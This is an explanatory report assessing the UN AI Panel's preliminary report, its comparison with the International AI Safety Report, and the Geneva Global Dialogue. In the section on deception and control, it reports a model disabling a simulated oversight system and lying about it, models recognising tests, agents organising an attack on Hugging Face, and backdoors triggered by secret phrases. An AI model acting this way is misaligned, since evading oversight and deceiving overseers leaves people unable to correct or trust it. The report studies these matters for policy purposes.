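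The researchers conclude that the divide is widening exponentially, but a count of models can exaggerate how much speakers of less-served languages lose. As the researchers point out, English is already so well served that another 10,000 models add little. Hugging Face also hosts only what developers choose to share, so the count misses closed chatbots that may handle Igbo fairly well. But developers sometimes list languages that their models barely handle, which makes coverage look better than it is. The Panel cites separate studies that found that gaps in performance are not narrowing.

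The most encouraging finding is that more than 1,000 poorly served languages already have the foundations for AI. Occhini and colleagues scored each language on 29 features, including digital text, internet access and education, and asked experts how much weight to give each feature. For many languages the text includes a Bible translation, but the finding holds when those translations are excluded. The Panel goes too far in writing that these languages "remain unserved", because all but 597 of them have at least three models or tools. The score measures only whether development is feasible, not whether the speakers want it, and the researchers say developers should ask them.

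Poor language coverage can be dangerous in medicine. Tigrinya has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The Panel reports that machine translation turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes, and that for a patient who had received intravenous antibiotics, it translated the drugs as "intravenous insecticides". The Panel doesn't name the translation system or give an error rate, so we can't tell from these examples how often such mistakes happen. They are especially hard to catch because people who rely on translation, such as a doctor who doesn't know Tigrinya, can't read the other language to check it.

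### What open models offer and what they cost

Open models are probably the quickest way for a poorer country to gain some control. The Panel compares four degrees of openness.

| Type of model | What the developer shares | Outsiders' control | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Greatest, but still insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Medium | Almost none |
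| Open-source | The weights and some of the materials behind them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development | The whole process, with outsiders taking part | Greatest | Almost none |

A proprietary model gives a country immediate access to the strongest AI without needing its own data centre. The developer can also block users who are planning crimes. But the country sends money and often sensitive data abroad, and has to accept safeguards designed for people elsewhere.

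Local developers can adapt an open-weight model themselves. The Panel cites crop-yield prediction and medical imaging as uses in the Global South. A ministry can test the model as often as it likes and keep using it even if relations with the developer's home country break down. But the ministry can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, so it may find that the model is bad at Tigrinya without learning why. With an open-source model, it could check whether the data contained any Tigrinya, add some and train again. Open development offers the most, because local engineers help build the model and learn how to do it.

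The Panel calls open development rare. Developers also rarely share the code they use to train their models. Stanford HAI found that they made it open source for four of 95 notable models in 2025.

The safety risk in the last column hardly changes after the first row. Anyone can already strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so sharing the training data as well gives a country more control with little extra risk. The large increase in risk comes from moving from proprietary to open-weight models. Countries that never use an open-weight model still share that risk, because a criminal can download it anywhere and attack a hospital in a country with weak defences. A poorer country that refused to adopt open models would therefore lose the benefits without being protected.

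Chinese developers have made this choice more pressing since the Panel wrote its report. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it led open-weight models on an independent index by early December. A country that fears losing access to American AI now has a strong alternative that it can keep on its own machines.

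Moonshot also tried to make the model safer by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The Panel's "almost none" therefore understates what a developer can do before releasing a model. But the previous version scored only 33%, so progress in general ability added far more hacking skill than the filtering removed.

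These models reduce a country's dependence on the United States more than its overall dependence on other countries. A country still needs chips to run them, and China cannot yet supply many. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Developers can also stop releasing their models' weights. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without doing so, Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Users can keep earlier Qwen models, but those will fall behind newer ones.

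### Does faster progress widen the gap?

Prices are the best evidence that poorer countries might catch up. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a service that costs a clinic $1,300 today would cost about $100 next year. But Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, and calculated that the top system would cost about $200 billion in 2030 if the trend continued. Fewer countries will therefore be able to build the best AI, even as more can afford to use good AI.

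Adoption has also been fast, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. The Panel says the Global South lags far behind, but it gives no comparable regional figures to show whether the gap is shrinking.

The Panel also cites studies in which AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers on the same task. This could help countries with few experienced professionals. A new accountant in Accra, for example, could do work that once took ten years' practice. But the studies compared workers who had the same tool, and many workers in poor countries lack such a tool or reliable internet. The International Monetary Fund found that jobs in emerging and developing economies are less exposed to AI and that these countries are less digitally prepared for it. They may therefore lose fewer jobs at first but also benefit less.

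Bengio's prediction, that continued rapid progress would widen the gap and a plateau would let others catch up, is hard to test because the result depends on whether the gap is measured in shares or absolute amounts. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the American share of compute was about 70% at the start of 2019 and about 75% in March 2025. It was lower in early 2022, when China's share peaked, so the shares do not show the United States steadily pulling away. But total compute is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Stanford HAI. If the United States has 72 units of compute and all countries other than the United States and China have 18, the difference is 54 units. After a year in which both grow at that rate, the difference is 178 units, although the shares are the same. The size of the lead may matter more for cyberattack and defence than for running a hospital's software, where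 the important thing is whether a country has enough compute.

A country can also fall further behind even if its delay in getting new models stays constant. Suppose it always uses models that are nine months old. When the length of tasks that AI agents could complete was doubling every 6.6 months, the best models could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the country's models could (2^(9/6.6)). At the more recent doubling time of 4.6 months, they can handle tasks about 3.9 times as long. This supports Bengio's prediction of continued growth, at least for the abilities that METR's measure captures.

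His hope for a plateau is less secure. Every country might eventually get equally good models, but they would still differ in electricity, training and institutions. Occhini and colleagues also see a risk in a slowdown. They estimated how many speakers had at least one ready-to-use conversational model in their language between 2020 and 2024, and found that the number grew very fast at first and then more slowly. They argue that developers turned to improving models in languages they already served instead of adding new ones. But growth would also have slowed because the largest languages already had models, so the data don't show whether this argument is right. Either way, the remaining languages have fewer speakers and less text, and companies have little commercial reason to serve them.

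## How does the report differ from the International AI Safety Report?

Much of what the Panel writes about testing and control had appeared five months earlier in the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. That report is more than three times as long and covers only general-purpose AI, mainly its risks. It is the better source on most subjects the two share, although it includes only evidence published before December 2025. The Panel covers many more subjects and reports to every UN member state.

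### A report that began at a summit

Governments asked for the Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Britain, as host, commissioned it and promised to run its secretariat until a permanent international institution exists, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025). The team released a preliminary version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and two shorter "key updates" later that year. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026.

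Thirty-three writers worked on the International AI Safety Report under Bengio, and none lists a frontier model developer as an employer. Specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to senior researchers, 18 companies, nearly 30 civil-society groups and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. The published list for the advisory panel has 29 countries plus the EU, the OECD and the UN, though the panel is often said to represent over 30 countries.

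The review of the International AI Safety Report was not wholly external. At least five of the civil-society groups that reviewed it, including the Alan Turing Institute, also employ one of its writers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on the text, which discusses their products, though the writers decided which comments to accept. The UN Panel's authors, by contrast, include employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

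| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | The Panel's *Preliminary Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly resolution |
| Authorship | 33 writers, with a chair who has final responsibility | 40 members, who are jointly responsible |
| Time taken | About a year, including planning | Under four months |
| Latest evidence | November 2025 | Start of June 2026 |
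| Length before references | About 155 pages | 46 pages |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage them | Benefits and harms of AI outside the military |
| Outside review | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society | None described |
| Disagreement | Sets out disputes among experts, with evidence gaps for each risk | "Broad consensus", with one list of seven evidence gaps |
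| Audience | Policymakers, especially at the AI summits | All UN member states, at the Global Dialogue |

Neither report recommends policies, but they handle disagreement differently because the Safety Report's writers do not have to agree on a common position. According to its disclaimer, the text may not reflect even its chair's views. Bengio and colleagues can therefore report that experts disagree about whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction, and explain why.

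The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside many of its citations. The asterisk appears to mark sources from AI companies, since the companies' own safety reports and threat reports all carry one. The Panel relies on similar sources but doesn't label them.

### What each report leaves to the other

The first edition of the Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to complement the Panel's work. But the Panel discusses the environment briefly and copyright only in passing, so a government that wants a scientific assessment of how AI affects authors and artists will find very little in either report.

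Only the Panel's report discusses at length farming, the world's languages, children's rights, the concentration of the AI industry and AI's benefits. The Safety Report mentions several of these subjects but has no section on any of them, so an education or agriculture ministry would learn little from it.

A regulator would learn more from the Safety Report. It has about 50 pages on managing risk, compared with about three in the Panel's chapter on governance. The Safety Report explains how developers can anticipate the ways a model might cause harm, what 12 companies have promised in their safety policies, and why it helps to combine several imperfect safeguards. It also covers tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's training to give it a hidden behavior. For example, a secret phrase might cause an otherwise normal model to leak data. Researchers have trained models to pursue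 simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether such an attack would work in practice.

The Panel's three stages of development all lead towards more powerful AI, whereas the Safety Report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030, one of which is stagnation. The OECD scenarios are more useful for planning because a government can check whether a policy would still make sense if progress stopped.

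The Panel makes firmer claims about chatbots and mental health than the Safety Report, but the Safety Report gives clearer evidence. It cites OpenAI data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. It finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, and notes that already vulnerable people tend to use AI more. This evidence does not support the Panel's phrase "documented deaths".

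### Deception and control

Both reports find that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes testing before release less reliable. They differ more on control. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It argues that this requires a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. For example, the same model could run a customer service chatbot and an agent with access to cloud computing, but only the agent would have a chance to copy itself to new machines.

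In February, the International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities. It describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers told a model to reach a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what it had done. But the Safety Report adds that models that behave like this usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

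The Panel cites similar behaviour and says that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain more freedom. It does not say whether existing systems could cause a serious loss of control, and it gives few details of the experiments. The Safety Report presents more evidence and reaches a more cautious conclusion.

Part of that conclusion is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could not yet work alone for long periods, but within months OpenAI's agents had organised the attack on Hugging Face. In the release for the Panel's September brief, Bengio said that the three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Those conditions are nearly the same as the ones in the Safety Report.

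The brief, however, defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face incident could meet that definition while it lasted, but it falls well short of the Safety Report's because people stopped the agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. A minister who reads Bengio's statement with the Safety Report's definition in mind could think that something much worse had happened.

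### Cyberattacks and dangerous pathogens

The Safety Report is better on how criminals use AI, while the Panel has newer evidence on how well AI finds software flaws. The Safety Report separates the growth of each type of attack from AI's contribution to it. For example, the amount of data stolen by ten major families of ransomware (software that criminals use to extort money) rose by 92.7%, but the report judges AI's part in the growth of data theft to be limited.

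The International AI Safety Report also describes a 2025 case in which an attacker used one developer's models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of a break-in, while people made the critical decisions. It reports no known real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish. The Panel cites Anthropic's account of what seems to be the same case to support a sentence about the dangers of open models, although the attacker used Anthropic's closed models.

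Both reports say that a model that finds software flaws can help attackers and defenders alike. The Safety Report considers it uncertain who will gain more. The Panel doesn't settle this either, but it is firmer about the threat, writing that AI could find and exploit flaws at a speed and scale "that outpaces traditional human teams". It has some reason to be firmer, because its case study of Mythos covers results that came after the Safety Report.

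The difference in evidence is largest for biological weapons. The Panel offers no study to support its statement that AI is lowering the expertise people need. The Safety Report has several:

- OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures.
- Researchers used AI to design a substantially altered virus, though one that infects bacteria and not people.
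- Only 3% of 375 specialised AI tools for biology had any safeguards.

Evidence on how much AI helps people is mixed. An Anthropic study found that AI gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards in 2025, partly because they could not rule out a danger through testing. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall effect on risk is very uncertain. The Panel reaches the same conclusion but does not explain why.

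### Jobs

On employment, the Panel mistakenly contrasts the United States with Denmark. The Safety Report undermines this contrast by citing national studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment. The Panel had the Safety Report in its reference list and could have avoided the mistake.

The Safety Report also gives more detail on who gains and loses work. After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%. In Britain, firms with many jobs exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. These results come from particular markets, so they cannot show what will happen to employment as a whole.

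The Panel is stronger on economic growth because it gives figures for the competing forecasts. The International AI Safety Report mostly describes the economists' dispute in words, though it explains the main causes well. Economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people, and about whether enough new work will appear. Both reports leave the outcome open.

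### How much the Panel borrows

The Panel cites the Safety Report series eight times. The series is the Panel's only source for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", which is central to the Panel's case for independent testing. It is also the only source for the Panel's general statement about alignment, the problem of making AI's behaviour match human goals and values. Other citations concern recent progress, the misuse of open models, biological risks and the weakness of existing governance.

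The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appears twice in the Panel's reference list, as numbers 10 and 21. Readers who check both to see how widely researchers share a view will find the same document.

When the Panel cites only the Safety Report for a claim, the two reports' agreement is not independent confirmation. A government that reads in both that outsiders should test AI models is reading the same argument twice. Even when the Panel cites the research directly, it often uses the same studies as the Safety Report, such as METR's work on time horizons. Besides Bengio, the people who worked on both reports include Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who were senior advisers to the Safety Report.

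The Panel's agreement with the Safety Report still has some value, because most of the Panel's members had no part in that report and could have rejected its arguments. They also come from a wider range of fields and countries, including Russia and Iran, which are not on the list of countries that nominated advisers to the Safety Report. However, the Panel's "broad consensus" does not show how many members accepted each argument. Confirming those arguments requires new evidence, such as the hundreds of bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. The Panel's chapters on health, education and languages hardly depend on the Safety Report, so the earlier report's influence is strong only on safety and governance.

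### Two reports with one chair

One argument against having both reports is that they duplicate work. They compete for the same experts and the same officials' attention, and a small government may have nobody with time to read 200 pages on AI. Both are also presented as exceptional. A UN press release calls the *Preliminary Report* "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, while Bengio's foreword to the Safety Report calls it the most rigorous assessment available. The UN's claim is true only if "global" refers to the UN's membership or the Panel's wider scope, because the Safety Report series began two years earlier.

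Sharing a chair makes it easier to divide the work between the two reports, but it also makes them more likely to have the same blind spots. Bengio has considerable influence over which questions each report covers, and his public statements attract attention to both. In February he wrote that work on the Safety Report had left him "hopeful". In July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he warned that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The statements are compatible, but many readers will take them as the judgments of two separate bodies. Agreement between the reports would be more informative if they had different chairs.

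The Panel's main advantage over the Safety Report is its legitimacy. The General Assembly appointed its members, and eight of them are from Africa. Only three African countries are on the Safety Report's list of nominating governments. The British government owns that report's copyright, and Britain's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, the institute Bengio founded. A country that took no part in the summits has good reason to trust the Panel more, even if the Panel's report contains less evidence.

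Smaller groups can start faster because they need less diplomacy. Although Guterres convened the UN's advisory body on AI in October 2023, about a week before the Bletchley summit, the Safety Report team had produced a preliminary version, two full editions and two updates by the time the Panel published its first report. Once the Panel existed, however, it wrote its report in a third of the time that the second Safety Report took, largely because it skipped outside review.

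The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members and is missing from the Safety Report's list of nominating governments. The Safety Report does not explain this absence, so the United States may not have had the same objection to both. American experts still contributed to both reports. Nine of the Safety Report's 33 writers work at American universities, and two Americans sit on the Panel.

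Britain promised to run the Safety Report's secretariat only until a permanent institution could take over. The Panel might become that institution, but merging the two now would risk losing the outside review that makes the Safety Report more reliable. The Panel could first ask some of the Safety Report's reviewers to read its 2027 draft.

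## What did governments do with the report?

Governments spent two days in Geneva discussing AI, with the Panel's report as their shared evidence. Those that mentioned the report welcomed it, but the meeting produced no rule, target or budget. Developing countries used the findings most, largely to support demands they had already made.

### The case for including every country

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, published the same day as the Panel's report, Rebecca Finlay (2026) set out what she wanted from the Dialogue in Geneva. She had helped run the meeting, as co-lead of its safety session, and she heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies. She contrasted the Panel with the G7 summit two weeks earlier, where heads of state sat with technology executives while the rest of the world looked on. She argued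 that a technology that affects everyone needs a scientific foundation open to every country.

The contrast is fair but incomplete. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington, confirm that executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch. But France, the host, also involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, and the UN launched its own commission of leaders and technology executives the day after the Panel's report. The G7 leaders also agreed on a text about protecting children online, which is much harder with 193 countries. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva that agreement among all UN members is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United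 Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

Finlay's main example of successful cooperation is aviation. In 1944 governments agreed to create the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that replaced differing national rules with one framework, and accident rates later fell sharply. This is a good argument for common rules, but the Panel and the Dialogue can offer only common evidence and a place to discuss it. Governments also had a stronger reason to cooperate on aviation, because an airline cannot fly abroad unless another country lets its aircraft land. An AI company can reach users in most countries before their governments have agreed to anything.

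She wanted Geneva to make progress on three things:

- **Coherence:** connecting separate efforts, such as the International AI Safety Report, a list of research priorities that experts drew up in Singapore, and a forthcoming safety report from the Global South.
- **Evaluation:** strengthening the government institutes that already test AI models, and linking their international network to the Panel.
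- **Open science:** committing to the infrastructure that researchers need to publish their work and check each other's results.

### Two days in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200, in Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 4,200, in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The highest counts probably include people who registered but did not come.

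The co-chairs had consulted widely for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The same difference appeared at the meeting.

The programme's four themes were AI's opportunities, the divides between countries, safety, and human rights. In the session on divides, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*.

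Most government speakers had three minutes, and the organisers switched off their microphones when time ran out. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, was cut off partway through its fourth proposal, and some countries never got to speak. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned in January against "two days of scripted national statements". The government plenaries came close to that, though the thematic sessions left more room for discussion.

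### How the Panel presented its findings

Bengio and Ressa presented the report on the first morning, followed by one member for each of its seven domains. Bengio also said that, in his own opinion, the present path was "seriously dangerous" and member states needed to "wake up", according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session.

The speakers passed on some of the report's weaker claims. Loreto Bravo, the Chilean member, repeated its mistaken contrast between the American and Danish job studies. The member presenting the science chapter said that advanced systems can detect tests and "execute active deception to pass validation", which is a stronger claim than the research on evaluation awareness supports.

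Baerbock told delegates that a reported 99% of deepfakes are sexual and 96% target women and girls. Those numbers match neither the Panel's report nor the study behind the report's figure. Ressa filled a gap in the report's account of a 14-year-old boy's suicide. She said his family's case had been settled this year, so a court is unlikely to decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

### What Guterres asked for

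Guterres drew three warnings from the report: AI is advancing faster than institutions can adapt, a few companies and countries hold most of the power, and AI-generated lies can be as persuasive as the truth. He then made demands that went well beyond the report.

The most specific demand was an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would have to test any system that children can reach, under independent oversight. They would also have to stop their AI from making sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove such images. If a child showed signs of distress, the system would have to stop and connect the child to a person. The Panel's evidence on abuse images and companion chatbots supports the pledge well.

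Guterres also wanted common methods for testing frontier models, and he wanted humans to make the decisions in high-stakes cases in courts, healthcare and policing. He promised to send the General Assembly his proposals for a Global Fund for AI for developing countries. More than 20 countries had already nominated centres for a new training network. He called public investment in poorer countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" compared with the nearly half a trillion dollars that private investors had put into AI infrastructure in a year. The UN's news report on the speech, Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, mistakenly gives the private figure as $500 trillion.

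He demanded that every major AI company disclose its carbon, water and land use and run all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. The Panel's report supports the call for disclosure but has no figures for judging whether the 2030 deadline is realistic.

Guterres called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control. He acknowledged that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, but said that AI "does not respect that line".

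### What the closing summary contains

The co-chairs wrote a summary after the meeting. In UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the UN's digital office lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that they observed:

- AI could greatly help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs sustained investment.
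- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the co-chairs' observations and are not binding. They include no funding amount, deadline or duty for companies. They don't mention the Panel, although the first point repeats its argument that access alone is not enough.

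Civil-society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, such as bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas contain no such bans. India's minister had told the meeting that it was "a deciding forum", according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the transcript of the second day, but this evidence suggests that it was only a place for discussion.

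### Which governments used the findings

The transcripts contain 56 statements from the government speakers' list, including those on behalf of groups. Ten mention the Panel or its report, and only about four refer to the report's contents. Most governments used their few minutes to describe their national strategies. Some may have said more about the report in written statements, because many speakers ran out of time.

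| Speaker | Main message | Use of the Panel's work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Faster adoption and voluntary cooperation with companies | No mention |
| China | Equal rights to AI, open-source models and a central role for the UN | No mention |
| European Union | Trustworthy AI and rules based on risk | Welcomed the findings as evidence |
| Group of 77 and China | Capacity building and money for it | Cited the findings on concentration and capacity |
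| United Kingdom | Help for countries to use AI for their own goals | Called the Panel a source of shared understanding |
| India | Human oversight and smaller capacity gaps | No mention |

The United States had opposed UN governance of AI for months. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the UN in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). In February, Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, accused the Global Dialogue of helping to maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". The US position was slightly softer in June, when a senior State Department official was sceptical of supranational bodies but open to working with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*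 (2026).

The US government sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to Geneva. She argued that industry knows where AI stands and where it is heading, that government is less well informed, and that voluntary cooperation is therefore the only approach to security that can keep up. The Panel describes the same gap in knowledge but treats it as a reason for independent testing. Strickland's approach gives a government quick access to what companies know, but only while they choose to share it. In June, the United States had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release.

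China had praised the new UN bodies from the start. At their launch, deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu called the resolution behind them "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). In Geneva, industry minister Li Lecheng repeated China's support for the UN and called open-source AI "a shared asset for all humanity". He did not mention the Panel's warning that developers can do almost nothing about misuse once they have released an open model. China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, though Tanner and colleagues report doubts about whether it involves clear commitments.

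The European Union gave the Panel the clearest support of the three. Roberto Viola of the European Commission said the EU attached "particular importance" to the Panel's work, and in its published statement the EU asked for "a credible, independent scientific baseline". Viola offered Europe's experience of regulating AI by risk, but cited no specific finding. However, the EU had just postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

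Developing countries made the most direct use of the report. The Group of 77 and China said it confirmed, with scientific evidence, many concerns they had long raised about the concentration of chips, data and expertise. They asked for permanent programmes to build capacity, new voluntary funding and a Dialogue that leads to practical work. Their spoken statement did not mention the Panel's warnings about deceptive models and loss of control. Building capacity can help with safety, since a country needs its own experts to test a model, but money spent only on spreading AI would leave the safety problem unsolved.

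The smaller countries' priorities are clearer from their own statements. Costa Rica's minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean have more than 660 million people but receive only 1% of global AI investment. Malawi's minister described an "impossible choice" between accepting dangerous risks and being left behind. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". That order makes sense for rules a poor country cannot yet enforce, but criminals and careless companies will not wait for it to build capacity. Before the meeting, Tammsaar had told Kawamori of a fear that some countries might never catch up (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*).

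One group came close to contradicting the Panel. Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which China uses to support its work in the Global South. The group's statement proceeds "from the premises that AI is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology". As a description of present AI, this is the opposite of the Panel's main warning, but the group may have meant it as an aim, because it also asked countries to share risk assessments and safety test data.

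### How Geneva did on the three tests

Governments made some progress in Geneva on coordinating their work on AI. One session, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", looked at how existing initiatives could work together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as a way for smaller groups of countries to develop compatible rules without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested agreeing on a minimum by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. An AI company in Nairobi could then use much of the same paperwork to sell in Europe and Singapore. But Chatham House warns that the approach cannot bind the United States or China and could make rules more fragmented if governments handle it badly.

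The UN has the same problem internally. Its new online catalogue lists 623 projects to build AI capacity, run by 66 UN bodies, but only 87 (14%) involve more than one body. New groups also keep forming outside the UN. In late June ten partners, including Costa Rica, El Salvador and the EU, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. El Salvador co-chaired the UN meeting less than two weeks after joining this rival forum for AI diplomacy. Small countries have good reason to join several groups, but each new group adds to the work of making the groups' rules compatible.

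Progress on evaluation came mostly from outside the Dialogue. Germany announced a national institute to test advanced AI, and Singapore described its work with standards bodies on how to test generative models. Finlay had specifically asked for the testing institutes to be connected with the Panel, but the four areas in the co-chairs' summary contain no plan to do this. At a separate UN summit the same week, China's state-backed technology academy launched an international effort to build shared tests for foundation models. Stokel-Walker argues that such technical standards matter most when treaties are out of reach, because whoever writes a test helps decide what counts as safe.

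The Geneva meeting did worst on open science. Many governments praised open-source models, but letting people download a model is not the same as publishing research that anyone can check. The new training network and the Global Fund could both help researchers in poorer countries, but the meeting ended without money for the fund.

People who attended or followed the meeting were divided. At a discussion in late July, several experts told Tanner and colleagues that they were optimistic on balance. More than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape global AI governance. Others found the talks too abstract. At the Global Network Initiative's follow-up session, participants wanted the organisers to be more open about how they set the agenda, and wanted the communities AI affects to have more than a symbolic role.

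The sharpest criticism appeared on the same organisation's website. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) argue that the world did not need another conversation, because researchers and campaigners had documented most of the harms years earlier. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more debate from harms that are already clear, and to set expectations for companies on those harms, including mandatory disclosures. This proposal is useful because the evidence on jobs is still unsettled, whereas nobody needs another study to establish that companies should stop their models making sexual images of children.

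Aneja and Gupta are less fair when they criticise the Dialogue for largely leaving out AI in warfare, which its mandate excludes. They also describe the United States as absent, although Strickland spoke on the second day. Their broader point about power is still right, because the Dialogue cannot enforce anything. Even strong expectations would depend on national laws, buyers and public pressure to take effect.

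By Finlay's standard, the Geneva meeting achieved a little on coherence and almost nothing on the other two tests. A first meeting of so many governments was unlikely to achieve much more. Its more modest achievement was to give countries with little first-hand knowledge of AI the same evidence, on the same morning, as the countries that build it.

### From July to December

The Panel planned to continue with consultations and shorter briefs between its annual reports. Tanner and colleagues list the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures as planned topics. In September, the Panel instead published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, a sensible change after an incident so close to its main warnings.

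Experts at the July discussion doubted that the General Assembly's September session would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing bodies instead of writing new frameworks. In October the Assembly's president appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as the next co-chairs of the Dialogue.

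Britain has since proposed a more political route. On 30 November, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Panel's report describes weaknesses in the first three areas, so it could supply much of the evidence for the compact. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes agreement difficult, but a compact they signed would have more force than one signed only by countries that use AI without building it. Most of the countries at Geneva are not G20 members, so they would again have less say.

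### The timetable for 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel's next annual report, its first comprehensive one, will inform the meeting. By then the Panel will have had about ten months since its first report, which should leave time for outside review. Switzerland will host the next summit in a separate AI series in Geneva in June.

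The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO as the Dialogue's coordinator. Chatham House considers it the best body to do this. But the office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so the same officials will support both the scientists and the political meeting that receives their work. That strengthens the case for the firewall that Tucker and colleagues want.

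The Dialogue's future after May is uncertain. Guterres's term ends in December 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, which the General Assembly created, but could, Chatham House warns, give it less priority. The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, according to participants in the July discussion, while the Panel's members serve until February 2029. Governments could extend the Dialogue when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. If they do not, the Panel will still have to give them annual reports but will no longer have the meeting at which it presents them.

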